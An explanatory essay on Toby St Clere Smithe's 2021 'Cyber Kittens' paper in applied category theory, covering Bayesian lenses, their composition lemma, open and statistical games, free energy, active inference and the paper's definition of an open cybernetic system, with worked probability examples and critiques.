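# Toby St Clere Smithe's "Cyber Kittens" paper and the beginnings of categorical cybernetics

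## Where the paper came from and the mathematics it uses

Toby St Clere Smithe's *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) is a paper in applied category theory, the use of an abstract mathematics of connection and combination to describe systems outside pure mathematics. Smithe, then a doctoral student in experimental psychology at Oxford, proposes a definition of a "cybernetic system" that covers brains, his main example, and some machine-learning systems. He asks what these and other things that perceive and act have in common, and whether one can state it in a form that lets people build large systems out of small ones.

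Smithe first presented the material at the Applied Category Theory conference on 7 July 2020. He posted the preprint of *Cyber Kittens* on 26 January 2021. According to the reference list in Smithe (2024), *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)*, the published version appeared on 8 February 2021 in volume 333 of the *Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science*.

The slides for the talk, Smithe (2020), *Cyber Kittens or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, give a working definition, "If it perceives and acts, then it is a cybernetic system". He labelled it heuristic, and it is very loose, since it is unclear whether a thermostat, for example, perceives. The paper starts from the more specific observation that living and adaptive systems resist or avoid disturbances that would make their existence unsustainable, so they must sense their circumstances and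 respond. They usually have no direct access to the state of the world and have to infer it from the sense data it causes. His formal definition consists of a game, which defines what counts as doing well, a system that evolves in time, and a condition relating the two.

The day after the talk, someone asked Smithe whether the vision was to scale up the complexity of such agents. He answered in Perrone's discussion thread *July 7* (2020) that he thinks of it the other way round and wants to break big, hard-to-understand systems into smaller bits that he can understand. He granted that some effects emerge only in the whole and escape this treatment, but said a compositional approach at least alerts people to them.

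### How Smithe came to the question

Smithe began in neuroscience, with a project on the brain's "cognitive map", its internal representation of how the world is laid out. In his thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2023), he recalls finding no coherent framework for the project, because each research group had its own language and questions. He raised the same problem in the slides for a talk, *Compositional Active Inference* (2021), asking how models relate or plug together and how researchers can stop reinventing concepts.

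The idea behind the paper dates from 2018, when Smithe attended an Oxford workshop on open games, a way of building the games of economic theory from smaller pieces. There, he writes, he realised that open games had the same abstract structure as predictive coding, a theory of how the brain processes sensory information. He adds that turning this into mathematics took him longer than it should have.

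In 2019 Smithe joined the Adjoint School, a research school attached to the Applied Category Theory conference, where Brendan Fong, David Spivak, Bruno Gavranović and others were discussing autopoiesis, the self-perpetuation that characterises life. A blog post from that June, Smithe and Gavranović's *Behavioral Mereology* (2019), opens by asking what human beings, corporations, cells and "gliders" share. (Gliders are small patterns that move across the grid of a simple computer simulation, Conway's Game of Life.) *Cyber Kittens* asks recognisably the same question, but with different tools. The blog post used no probability or inference, and instead described parts and wholes and the constraints that one part's behaviour places on another's, as the speed of a bicycle's pedals limits the speed of its wheels.

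The paper's use of probability came from discussions Smithe had with Gavranović and Jules Hedges, a researcher in compositional game theory, at the Sixth Symposium on Compositional Structures (SYCO 6) in Leicester. Hedges spotted the right mathematical form for a Bayesian belief update. Smithe then proved that such updates compose, and this result became the technical core of the talk. He wrote out the proof and its background in a companion paper, Smithe (2020), *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically*, where he also credits Hedges with finding problems in an earlier version.

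Hedges also named the field. He coined "categorical cybernetics" in 2019, as Capucci (2023) recalls in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, and proposed it that year in a blog post that defined cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems. He repeats the definition in the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, where he remarks that "cybernetics" had been an academic dirty word for decades, after a wave of over-claiming in the 1960s and 70s.

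Smithe emphasizes inference, while Hedges emphasizes control. In the companion paper, Smithe connects the two by arguing that a system that aims to control some aspect of its environment must keep a representation of that aspect, and that because the system receives only noisy signals from its environment, it must somehow invert the process that produced them. The first step is open to dispute, since a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without any obvious representation of the weather. In *Cyber Kittens* itself, Smithe introduces the internal model as something researchers commonly assume successful organisms have, which seems a fair way to put it. The mathematics then describes what follows for systems that do have such a model.

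### Categories and channels

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. When one arrow ends where another begins, they combine into a single arrow, called their composite, which amounts to doing the first and then the second. Every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is combined with unchanged. In a chain of arrows, it makes no difference which neighbours you combine first. For example, the objects could be railway stations and the arrows journeys between them. Oxford to Reading followed by Reading to London makes a journey from Oxford to London, and staying at a station is its identity arrow.

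In Smithe's paper, the objects are spaces of possibilities and the arrows are stochastic channels. A stochastic channel c : X → Y sends each input x to a probability distribution over outputs, and c(y | x) is the probability of y given x. For example, a channel from X = {leak, no leak} to Y = {low pressure, normal pressure} can describe how a leak affects the pressure in a household boiler. If the probability of low pressure is 0.8 with a leak and 0.1 without one, then the probabilities of normal pressure are 0.2 and 0.9, and these four numbers define the channel completely.

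Now add a warning light, through a second channel d : Y → Z. Say the light comes on with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and, because the sensor is cheap, with probability 0.1 when it is normal. To get from leaks straight to lights, you sum over everything the pressure might have been:

(d • c)(z | x) = Σ_y d(z | y) · c(y | x)

With a leak, the light comes on with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Without a leak, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The pressure no longer appears in the description, though the leak affects the light only through it. Smithe notes that for finite sets this calculation is matrix multiplication of the two probability tables.

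Channels can also run side by side, and the theory includes operations for copying and discarding values. (Mathematicians call a category with these operations a copy-delete category. It is a Markov category if running any channel and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input.) Running a random channel once and copying its output differs from copying its input and running the channel on each copy. For example, two copies of one coin toss always agree, but two separate tosses of a fair coin agree only half the time. The two procedures are equivalent only for deterministic channels.

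### Priors and Bayesian inversion

The boiler's channels run from causes to effects, but someone reading the pressure gauge wants to infer the cause from the effect. To do that they need a prior, which is their probability distribution over hidden causes before the observation. Smithe calls any probability distribution a "state" and treats it as a channel whose input set has only one element, so the distribution can't vary with the input. A prior π on X can therefore be composed with c to predict the observation. If the owner of an old boiler gives a leak a probability of 0.2, the predicted probability of low pressure is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24.

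A prior and a channel together make a generative model, an account of how hidden causes produce what the observer sees. Smithe uses the example of a cinema, where the projector determines what is on the screen and the screen reflects light onto the viewer's retinas. The viewer has to infer the picture from the light alone.

Bayesian inversion is the working back. Given c and π, the Bayesian inversion c†π is a channel from Y to X, and for finite sets Bayes' rule gives it as

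c†π(x | y) = c(y | x) · π(x) / Σ_x′ c(y | x′) · π(x′)

The numerator is the probability that x was the cause and y the result. The denominator is the total probability of y from any cause, which is the 0.24 from above when y is low pressure. So for the old boiler, the probability of a leak given a low reading is 0.16 / 0.24, or two thirds.

Suppose instead that the boiler is new and its owner starts from a prior of 0.01. The channel and the reading are the same, but the answer is now 0.008 / 0.107, about 7%. As Smithe stresses, a channel has one inverse for each prior. Much of the machinery in *Cyber Kittens* exists because of this. If a channel had a single inverse, you could invert a chain of channels by inverting each one and composing the inverses in the opposite order. Instead, each channel in the chain needs its own prior, and something has to supply it.

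Smithe distinguishes the inversion c†π, a channel covering every possible observation, from the Bayesian update c†π(y), the single posterior distribution after observing y. The formula is undefined when its denominator is zero, which happens when the prior and the channel together give an observation zero probability. The inversion can take any value at such an observation, so two correct inversions may disagree there. With continuous quantities, the sums become integrals, and an inversion may not exist without further assumptions.

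### Lenses and optics

A lens is a pair of maps, one forwards and one backwards, in which the backward map may also use the forward map's input. Computer scientists developed lenses for databases. In a phone's address book, for example, the forward map ("view") takes a contact and returns the street address. The backward map ("update") takes the contact and a new address, and returns the contact with the address changed. It needs the old contact because the new address does not include the name or phone number.

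In symbols, the forward map is v : X → Y and the backward map is u : X × Y → X. A second lens might view and update the postcode inside an address, with forward map w : Y → Z and backward map t : Y × Z → Y. Chaining the two gives a lens from contacts to postcodes. Its forward map sends a contact x to w(v(x)). Given x and a new postcode z′, its backward map looks up the current address v(x), puts the new postcode into it, and puts the corrected address back into the contact.

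(x, z′) ↦ u(x, t(v(x), z′))

The return trip cannot start until the outward trip has supplied the old address, v(x), because that address is what t corrects.

Smithe observed that Bayesian inference has much the same shape. The prior corresponds to the old contact, the observation to the new address, and the posterior to the updated contact. The analogy is imperfect because a database update overwrites the old entry completely, while the owner of the old boiler only raises a probability from 0.2 to two thirds. The types also differ, since the backward map takes in a whole distribution over causes and a database update would take in one definite record.

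More generally, the value a lens receives can have a different type from the value it sends out. A lens from (X, A) to (Y, B) has a forward map X → Y and a backward map X × B → A, so a system can, for example, send out an action and receive a payoff. An optic generalises this further. Its forward part produces an output and a stored intermediate value, and its backward part uses that stored value and whatever comes back. A lens is the special case in which the stored value is a copy of the original input.

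### Predictive coding and active inference

Neuroscientists also propose two-way traffic of this kind in the cortex. In predictive coding, one group of neurons represents the brain's current prediction of its input, and another represents the prediction error, the difference between that prediction and what arrived. Predictions travel outwards towards the senses and errors travel inwards. People stop hearing a fridge hum but notice when it cuts out, roughly as one would expect if the brain mostly passes on errors. Smithe traces the theory to vision research that sought to explain why neural activity can fall as signals become less surprising. Later models stack such circuits in a hierarchy, with more abstract representations further from the eye. It bothered Smithe that modellers typically derived the equations for each new hierarchy from scratch, when the equations for one level already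 looked like something you could plug into the next.

Active inference extends the same idea to behaviour. When what an organism senses contradicts its expectations, it can revise its beliefs or act to make its expectations come true. Someone who expects a warm living room and walks into a cold one may conclude that the boiler has failed, and may also turn the heating up. In the theory, both responses result from approximate Bayesian inference with the same generative model. Smithe describes the second as inferring which actions will bring the organism's state, or its beliefs about that state, closer to what it expects. On this account, a goal is a strong prior about what the organism will sense.

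## Bayesian lenses: how belief updates combine

To assemble a model of perception from separate levels, you need to know how one belief update combines with the next. Smithe takes this up first in *Cyber Kittens*, and the object he builds for it is the Bayesian lens. Its forward part is a channel c : X → Y, which predicts observations from causes. Its backward part takes a prior π on X and returns a channel from Y to X, which turns observations into beliefs about their causes. (In the general version the backward channel may run between two other spaces, from B to A, as with the lenses that send out an action and receive a payoff.)

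The backward part of a Bayesian lens needs the whole prior as its argument, so the backward map of a database lens, which takes in one definite record, would not work for beliefs. If an ordinary channel took in an old cause and an observation, feeding it an equal mixture of two priors would give an equal mixture of its two answers. Bayesian inversion doesn't preserve mixtures in this way, as Smithe notes in the companion paper. Suppose the ground is wet with probability 0.9 if it has rained and 0.1 if it hasn't. On seeing wet ground, someone with a prior of 0.2 for rain should move to 0.69, and someone with a prior of 0.8 should move to 0.97. The average of those two answers is 0.83, but starting from the average prior, 0.5, gives 0.9.

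Smithe calls a lens exact if its backward part gives the Bayesian inversion of its channel for every prior. Any other lens between the same spaces counts as approximate, however inaccurate it is. Even a lens whose backward part always returns "50% chance of rain" qualifies. In *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference*, Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe (2023) see this looseness as useful, since exact inversion is often intractable and the extra lenses allow approximations.

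Smithe points out in *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021) that even exact lenses break some of the laws that database designers impose, because a Bayesian update doesn't overwrite the old belief. One law requires a second update to erase the first. But if you find two patches of wet ground, one after the other, and they depend only on the weather, your belief in rain should rise from 0.2 to 0.69 to 0.95, so the first patch still counts. This seems like the right behaviour for a theory of perception.

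### The composition rule

Take a channel c : X → Y followed by a channel d : Y → Z. The forward part of the combined lens is the composite channel d • c. Going backwards there is a gap to fill, because the backward part of d needs a prior on Y, and the observer only has a prior π on X. Smithe's rule is to push π forward through c. Call the result σ, so that σ = c • π. The backward part of the combined lens at π is then

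c†π • d†σ

which means that you first use d†σ to get from the observation to a belief about Y, and then use c†π to get from there to a belief about X.

The example now also has an alarm that detects damp. It sounds with probability 0.8 if the ground is wet and 0.1 if it isn't. The prior probability of rain is 0.2. The alarm goes off, and you want to know whether it has rained.

- Pushing the prior forward gives wet ground a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.
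- With that as the prior, the probability of wet ground after an alarm is 0.8 × 0.26 / (0.8 × 0.26 + 0.1 × 0.74) = 0.208 / 0.282, or 0.738.
- The probability of rain is 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.692 if the ground is wet and 0.02 / 0.74 = 0.027 if it is dry.
- Averaging over the two gives 0.738 × 0.692 + 0.262 × 0.027 = 0.518.

You can also skip the ground. The alarm sounds with probability 0.73 if it has rained and 0.17 if it hasn't, so the probability of rain after an alarm is 0.146 / 0.282, which is again 0.518.

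The agreement depends on using the right prior for the ground. If the person interpreting the alarm knows nothing about the weather and treats wet and dry ground as equally likely, they will assign wet ground a probability of 0.889 after an alarm, and the chain then gives rain a probability of 0.618. Each step applies Bayes' rule correctly to the prior it received, but the final probability is too high by 0.1.

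Smithe's Lemma 2.13 is the general version of the agreement: if two exact lenses fit end to end, the backward part of their composite is the Bayesian inversion of the composite channel, up to a qualification about impossible observations. His slogan for it is "Bayesian updates compose optically". For finite sets the proof takes a few lines. Write τ = d • σ for the predicted distribution over final observations, and take any z that τ allows. Then

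(c†π • d†σ)(x | z)

= Σ_y c†π(x | y) · d†σ(y | z)

= Σ_y [c(y | x) · π(x) / σ(y)] · [d(z | y) · σ(y) / τ(z)]

= [Σ_y d(z | y) · c(y | x)] · π(x) / τ(z)

= (d • c)(z | x) · π(x) / τ(z)

and the last line is Bayes' rule for the whole chain. The σ(y) in the denominator comes from inverting c, and the σ(y) in the numerator is the prior for inverting d. They cancel only because they are the same distribution. With a uniform prior for the ground they don't cancel, and the leftover factors favour wet ground, which σ considers unlikely. That is where the extra tenth came from.

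### Impossible observations and parallel updates

The qualification is needed because two correct inversions may disagree on observations with probability zero under the model. Smithe therefore states the lemma up to "almost equality". For finite sets, two channels are almost equal with respect to a distribution if they agree on every input with positive probability under that distribution.

These arbitrary answers are harmless inside a chain. If σ gives a middle value y probability zero, then so does d†σ after any observation that could occur, and whatever c† does at y gets no weight. Smithe wrote in the companion paper that inversions of finite distributions are unique, and in the thesis added the necessary qualification "over the support", meaning on the values that have positive probability.

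Braithwaite and colleagues remove the ambiguity by changing the types. In their "dependent" Bayesian lenses, the set of observations that the backward part accepts depends on the prior and contains only the possible ones. The lemma then holds as a strict equality. This works for finite sets and for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, but they concede that the approach requires a strong assumption in general. It also doesn't cover what to do after observing something the model ruled out, which shows that the model is wrong.

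The lemma covers updates in sequence, but combining updates in parallel can give the wrong answer. For example, two neighbouring gardens always get the same weather, with a 0.2 chance of rain, and both lawns are wet. Inverting the two channels jointly gives a probability of 0.162 / 0.170, or 0.95, that it rained on both. Inverting each channel separately and multiplying gives 0.692 × 0.692 = 0.48, along with a 43% chance that it rained in exactly one garden, which the prior ruled out. Smithe states in the thesis that, in general, separate inversion is right only when the prior treats the two causes as independent. Braithwaite and colleagues remark that parallel composition also carries over, in a weaker technical sense, but the garden example seems to count against that claim.

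### The general form and the result's history

Smithe's construction is much more general than the alarm example needs. For each space X, he forms a category of the channels that depend on a prior on X. A channel c : X → Y turns anything that depends on a prior on Y into something that depends on a prior on X, by pushing the prior forward as before. The Grothendieck construction, a standard way of gluing a family of categories into one, then produces a single category whose arrows are the Bayesian lenses, and it automatically gives the rule for composing them.

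He next rewrites these lenses as optics so that he can combine them with open games, which researchers commonly define using optics. This also allows more exotic lenses, but he says in Remark 3.8 that the games in the paper don't use the extra generality, except to justify drawing them as string diagrams. A reader who only wants the lemma can skip the optics.

Smithe proves the lemma in the companion paper, not in *Cyber Kittens*. He proves it for finite distributions, for continuous ones, and abstractly for any category of channels with copying and deleting. Hedges had noticed that the update map has the form of a lens. Braithwaite and Hedges worked out the dependent version in a 2022 preprint, and the 2023 paper merges that preprint with Smithe's. In his thesis, Smithe claims the original definition and result as his own, credits Braithwaite and Hedges with solving the divide-by-zero problem,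 and calls the joint paper the canonical summary.

The equation is elementary, and Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs had already shown that inversions compose in reverse order when every space comes with a fixed distribution. Braithwaite and colleagues object that if the distributions are fixed in advance, you can no longer think of updating as a process that takes in an observation and produces a new belief. Smithe let the prior vary and proved that the inversions then compose as lenses do. The lens pattern has some value of its own because it also appears in backpropagation, the method for training neural networks. There, the derivative of a chain of functions is the product of the derivatives of its steps, each evaluated at the value passed forward by the earlier steps. Braithwaite and colleagues therefore call the lemma a chain rule for Bayesian updating.

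Composing Bayesian lenses also has a statistical use. Suppose a system jumps between states with unknown probabilities, and you want to learn those probabilities from a record of the states it visited. You can build the Bayesian inversion for a record of any length from copies of the inversion for a single jump. If you later find that you can only see the states through a noisy sensor, you add a lens for the sensor and keep the rest.

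### Two-way wiring in the cortex

Smithe draws a conclusion about brains from the lemma. Connections between areas of the mammalian cortex commonly run in both directions, and researchers had already used predictive coding to explain why. In Corollary 4.12, he argues that the abstract structure of Bayesian inference also justifies this wiring, because the way updates compose means that a system that carries out Bayesian inference "compositionally" must have this two-way structure. This explains the cortex only if the brain does Bayesian inference, its model has levels that can be inverted one at a time, and inverting them requires signals in both directions between levels.

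The lemma assumes that the brain does Bayesian inference, so it can't support that claim. *Canonical microcircuits for predictive coding* (Bastos, Usrey and colleagues, 2012), the review Smithe cites for the anatomy, describes it as generally accepted that the brain constructs explanations of its sensory input. That is a weaker claim, since a brain could do so without following Bayes' rule. If exact inversion is usually intractable, the brain would have to use approximate lenses. These compose too, but the lemma doesn't show how good the composite is.

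The evidence for levels is better. Anatomists divide the cortex into six layers by depth and rank its areas in a hierarchy that starts near the senses. Bastos and colleagues report that connections to higher areas start mostly in the superficial layers and end in layer 4, while connections back to lower areas start mostly in the deep layers and end outside layer 4. They call this a simplification, and they also describe connections between areas several steps apart, which a plain chain leaves out. If rain could also short-circuit the alarm directly, you could no longer infer rain from a belief about the ground alone.

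The lemma establishes that local inversion is enough, at least for exact inference in a chain. Each level needs a prediction from the level above and a belief from the level below, so signals in both directions would be sufficient. But this doesn't show that the brain needs signals in both directions. In the alarm example, the brain could store the number 0.518 and look it up whenever the alarm sounds. Even if the inference goes through the ground, the brain could store 0.738, 0.692 and 0.027, and every signal would then run from the alarm towards the rain.

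This stops working when the prior changes. If the forecast raises the chance of rain from 0.2 to 0.6, the predicted chance of wet ground goes from 0.26 to 0.58, and an alarm now means wet ground with probability 0.917. Whoever is interpreting the alarm needs that new prediction. Expectations in a living brain presumably change all the time, so it is reasonable to expect signals in both directions. But Smithe's argument that they are necessary relies mostly on the word "compositionally" and on an unstated assumption that each lens occupies its own patch of tissue, whereas a computer can run both directions of a lens on one processor.

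Two-way wiring is also weak evidence for Bayesian inference in particular. Backpropagation has the same lens structure, and neuroscientists have traditionally thought that feedback connections adjust responses to the context, such as where the animal is attending. The lemma isn't specific to predictive coding either, because the signal travelling inwards from the senses is an updated belief in a Bayesian lens but an error in predictive coding.

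To tell these accounts apart, you have to look at what the connections carry. Predictive coding requires feedback strong enough to suppress the cells that signal errors. Bastos and colleagues cite experiments on neighbouring areas of mouse cortex in which feedback could drive its targets as strongly as feedforward connections do. They also cite an experiment in which activating deep cells in the primary visual cortex cut visual responses in the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, by 76%. They found the evidence on feedback between cortical areas more complicated, and say their review aims "to speculate" about what each layer does. A critique of their model, *Is predictive coding theory articulated enough to be testable?*, concluded that a gap remained between the formalism and concrete neural mechanisms, and that the central issue was how the brain computes the error signals.

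More recent experiments have looked for prediction errors in the superficial layers, where the theory places them. *The representation of omitted sounds in the mouse auditory cortex* found that responses to a missing sound were most prominent there. Omissions make a cleaner test than the usual method of inserting an odd sound into a regular series. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions of sounds in a predictable sequence* explains that an odd sound causes its own sensory response and is also an omission of the expected sound. *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction* describes a human brain-imaging experiment with striped patterns. The researchers could decode expected orientations equally well from all layers of the primary visual cortex, but unexpected ones selectively from the superficial layers.

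These results fit predictive coding, but they also fit other explanations. *The primate claustrum as a hub for precision weighting of prediction errors across the cortical hierarchy* cautions that different mechanisms can produce similar mismatch responses, and that experimenters can manipulate top-down signals only indirectly. *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* again found that predictability had the strongest effects in the superficial layers of the primary visual cortex. The neurons were most sensitive to low-level features of the image, such as edges, but were most affected by the unpredictability of higher-level features. This does not fit easily with a simple chain in which each level predicts only the one directly below it, because you would then expect a neuron's errors to concern the features it represents.

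## From inference problems to cybernetic systems

A Bayesian lens may update beliefs well or badly, but its definition includes no standard for judging the update. Smithe gets a standard from open games, then asks how a physical system, such as a brain or a computer, could come to play these games well.

### Open games

Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, defined an open game as consisting of:

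- a set of strategies;
- a play function, which turns each strategy into a lens;
- a best response function, which takes a context and a current strategy and returns the strategies that are best there.

A context is what you need to know about the outside world to work out how well a strategy does. It consists of what happened before the game and how the environment will respond to each possible output. Suppose someone looks at the sky and decides whether to take an umbrella. A strategy is a rule, such as "take it if it's cloudy". The context might be a cloudy sky, together with a payoff of 5 for taking the umbrella and 1 for leaving it. The best responses are all the rules under which the person takes the umbrella when it's cloudy, whatever they do when it's sunny, because the sky in this context is cloudy.

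An equilibrium is a strategy that is a best response to itself. With one player, the best strategy doesn't depend on the current one, but with two players it can. Ghani and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to show why they don't give every game one score to maximise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, so the equilibrium payoffs are (1, 1), although a single agent controlling both players would choose (2, 2).

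Smithe builds on a later version of open games, from Bolt, Hedges and Zahn's *Bayesian open games* (2019), which adds chance and incomplete information. The context of a game can now include something no player sees but that affects both what the players observe and their payoffs, such as the true condition of a used car. *Bayesian open games* uses optics because ordinary lenses made of random functions don't compose properly.

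### Inference as a game

In Smithe's statistical games, the lenses are Bayesian lenses, and a context consists of a prior π and an environment k. The environment is a channel that takes the system's predicted observation and returns an actual one. The weather doesn't depend on anyone's predictions, so in the rain example k ignores its input and always returns "wet". An environment that responds to its input becomes useful once the system can act.

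*Cyber Kittens* describes four main games:

- **Maximum likelihood.** The player chooses a probability distribution over observations, and maximises the probability it gives to what the environment returns.
- **Bayesian inference.** The forward channel is given. The player chooses the backward channel, and minimises a cost that is lowest for the exact posterior.
- **Variational autoencoder.** The player chooses both channels from limited families, and minimises the same kind of cost. (A variational autoencoder is a machine-learning model in which one neural network compresses data into a code and another reconstructs the data from it.)
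- **Active inference.** The player chooses channels for sensing and for acting, and selects actions that make the expected sensations likely.

Smithe's maximum likelihood formula averages probabilities, whereas statisticians normally average the logarithms of probabilities. If the ground is wet on 70% of days, the usual method gives 0.7 as the probability of wet ground. Smithe's formula gives 1, because an estimate of 1 scores 0.7 and an estimate of 0.7 scores only 0.58. The two methods agree for a single observation.

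### Free energy

The cost in the Bayesian inference game is the free energy. Suppose you observe y and are considering q as your new distribution over causes. Then, using natural logarithms,

F(q) = Σ_x q(x) · [−log c(y | x)] + Σ_x q(x) · log [q(x) / π(x)]

The left-hand sum is large if q favours causes that make y unlikely. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when q equals the prior, so F is small when q explains the observation without moving further from the prior than necessary.

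In the rain example, the prior probability of rain is 0.2 and the ground is wet.

- If you keep the prior, the divergence is zero and the free energy is 1.863.
- If you become certain that it rained, the free energy is 1.715.
- If you adopt the exact posterior, 0.692, the free energy is 0.781 + 0.566 = 1.347.

No answer scores below 1.347. The reason is an identity that Smithe (2021) proves in *Polynomial Life*, a follow-up paper:

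F(q) = (divergence of q from the exact posterior) − log p(y)

Here p(y) is the total probability of the observation, 0.26 for wet ground. The choice of q doesn't affect p(y), so F is lowest when the divergence is zero, which leaves −log 0.26 = 1.347. Computing F requires neither the exact posterior nor p(y). This saves no work with two possible causes, but in a large model p(y) may be a sum over too many causes to enumerate.

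Smithe concludes that minimising this cost is equivalent to exact Bayesian inversion. This holds for the prior and observations that the context supplies. If the ground is always wet, a lens that returns 0.692 for wet ground and a wrong value for dry ground is still a best response.

A more serious problem affects a second version of the cost, though not the original. In this version, Smithe averages the beliefs over all observations before measuring their distance from the prior. He says that the two versions are equal by linearity of expectation, but the divergence isn't linear. They agree if the environment always returns the same observation. If it instead returns wet ground 26% of the time, as the model predicts, the original cost is 0.573 for exact inference and 0.816 for ignoring the ground and always giving rain a probability of 0.08. The averaged version raises the cost of exact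 inference to 0.888 and leaves the other at 0.816, which gives ignoring the ground the lower cost. Smithe defines one of his generalised autoencoder games using only the averaged version, and the same equation reappears in *Polynomial Life*.

With the original cost function, the composition lemma also applies to inference games, so the best response for a chain of channels is the composite of the best responses for the individual channels.

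The variational autoencoder game is harder because the player also chooses the forward channel. Smithe states that a best response pairs the forward channel that makes the data most likely with the backward channel that best approximates its inverse. But the player minimises only the sum of the two terms in the identity above. If no available backward channel is exact, the lowest total may come from a forward channel that fits the data slightly worse but is easier to invert.

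### Acting towards a goal

The active inference game couples two autoencoder games, one for sensations and one for actions, at each level of a hierarchy that runs from abstract to detailed. Each game takes the other's variable as an additional input, so the predicted sensation can depend on the action and the action on the sensation. At the bottom level, the system sends an action into the environment, which returns a sensation.

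As in active inference generally, a strong prior over sensations serves as the goal. Suppose someone expects their living room to feel like 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1. It will be 15 degrees with the heating off and 19 with it on. Ignoring a constant, the surprise (minus the log probability) of a temperature is half its squared distance from 20, measured in standard deviations. The surprise is 12.5 with the heating off and 0.5 with it on, so they turn it on. If their standard deviation were 10, the figures would be 0.125 and 0.005, and they would have little reason to turn it on.

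An obvious objection is that wanting a room to be warm is different from expecting it to be. In this example, someone with the strong prior who reads 15 degrees on a thermometer with a standard deviation of 1 should conclude that the room is at 17.5, so the strong goal also distorts their perception. Smithe says one can show that the best response selects actions that make the expected "goal" state likely, but he cites earlier work on active inference instead of deriving this for the composite game. In slides from the month after the conference, *Active Inference and Compositional Cybernetics* (2020), he adds that one could build in the goal of maximising utility, though he had no time for the details.

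The game also infers the causes of sensations and actions separately, a common simplification called the mean-field approximation. As with the neighbouring gardens, this loses any correlation between the two.

### Dynamical realisation

A game specifies which strategy is best but not how to find it. Smithe adds this process using dynamical systems, which have an internal state, a rule for updating the state when an input arrives, and a rule for producing an output from it.

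A dynamical realisation (Definition 4.7) of an open game consists of a second game and a translation of contexts. The second game has the same input and output types, but its lenses are made of dynamical systems. The translation turns each static context into one that runs in time. Smithe intends the translated context to keep emitting the same prior and applying the same channel k, but he does not require it to.

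For example, suppose a hidden quantity z has the prior N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that an observation of it has the distribution N(z, 1). The observed value is 2. Since the prior and the observation are equally reliable, the exact posterior mean is halfway between them, at 1. A simple system could store a single estimate of z and improve it gradually. Up to a constant, the cost of an estimate is

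(2 − z)² / 2 + z² / 2

The slope of this cost is 2z − 2. Taking a small step downhill gives the update

z ← z + 0.1(2 − 2z)

The estimate starts at 0 and moves to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, each step removing a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. This is gradient descent. According to the slides for Smithe's conference talk, a variational autoencoder does the same thing to the parameters of its channels.

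### The definition of an open cybernetic system

Definition 4.8 is the one the whole paper builds towards. In terms of the example, an open cybernetic system has the following parts:

1. **An optimisation game**, meaning an open game whose best strategies maximise a fitness function. The function first sends a strategy and its context to a point in a "fitness landscape" M, and then scores that point. Here a strategy is an estimate of z, and its fitness is minus the cost.
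2. **A dynamical realisation of that game.** Here it is the system that stores and updates z.
3. **For every context, a dynamical strategy.** Plugging the resulting system into the translated context gives a closed system, whose set of possible states Smithe calls Z. Here the environment always supplies 2, and the only thing that changes is the estimate.
4. **A projection ν from Z to M**, so that the fitness function can score states of the running system. Here it reads off the estimate.
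5. **A fixed point ζ\*** in Z, meaning a state that the update leaves unchanged. Here it is z = 1. For some equilibrium strategy σ* of the static game, it must satisfy φ(ν(ζ\*)) ≤ φ_G(σ\*, context), where φ scores points of M and φ_G is the whole fitness function.

Smithe explains that this condition forces the system's behaviour to coincide with a process of iteratively improving its strategies. The estimate that moves from 0 towards 1 behaves like that. But many systems that don't improve at all also satisfy the definition. (The objections below come from reading the printed text, and not from a published critique.)

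If the sign of the update is reversed, so that z ← z − 0.1(2 − 2z), the value 1 is still a fixed point, because 2 − 2z is still zero there. But an estimate that starts at 0 moves to −0.2, then −0.44, and continues away from 1, while its cost rises from 2 to 2.44 and then 3.07. The system gets steadily worse at the game and still meets Smithe's definition, which requires a fixed point but not convergence to it. A system that never changes its estimate also meets the definition, because every state is then a fixed point. A related gap appears in evolutionary game theory, where static concepts of evolutionary stability match dynamic stability only imperfectly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*.

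The condition is even looser about the projection, which only has to exist. It can be a constant map that sends every state to the point in M corresponding to the equilibrium strategy. Every state then has the equilibrium's fitness, whatever the system does. For example, the update z ← 0.9z ignores the observation and settles at 0, but with this projection 0 counts as a "fitness-maximising" fixed point. On this reading, any realisation with a fixed point in each context satisfies the condition, provided the game has an equilibrium.

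The inequality doesn't help either. Smithe defines fitness as something to maximise, and no strategy beats the equilibrium in its own context, so requiring the fixed point to score "at most" as much as the equilibrium excludes no state that corresponds to a strategy. The inequality would be a real constraint if φ were a cost, and perhaps Smithe intended this, since he states most of his games as minimisation problems. The published version has the same inequality. The proceedings series, EPTCS, keeps its archive on the preprint server, which lists only one version of *Cyber Kittens*, uploaded by EPTCS.

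To exclude these cases, the definition would need to fix the projection in advance, reverse the inequality, and require states near the fixed point to move towards it. The existing definition may also be too strict in one respect. If the environment's value jumped randomly between 1 and 3, the estimate would keep moving, so there would be no fixed point unless the system responded to the average.

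### The claims about existing systems

Smithe claims that his definition covers two existing frameworks. The first is the free-energy framework in neuroscience, which models perception and action as minimising free energy. He states in Theorem 4.10 that its discrete-time version gives a category of open cybernetic systems, as long as the channels have Gaussian noise with low variance. In Theorem 4.13 he states the same for deep variational autoencoders, with a wider class of distributions. The state that evolves in the autoencoders is a set of parameters, while in the free-energy framework the beliefs evolve as well.

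Corollary 4.14 applies Theorem 4.13 to Kai Ueltzhöffer's 2018 "deep active inference agent" and states that the agent realises an active inference game. Smithe also conjectures that sampling algorithms, which approximate a posterior by drawing many random values, give another category of cybernetic systems.

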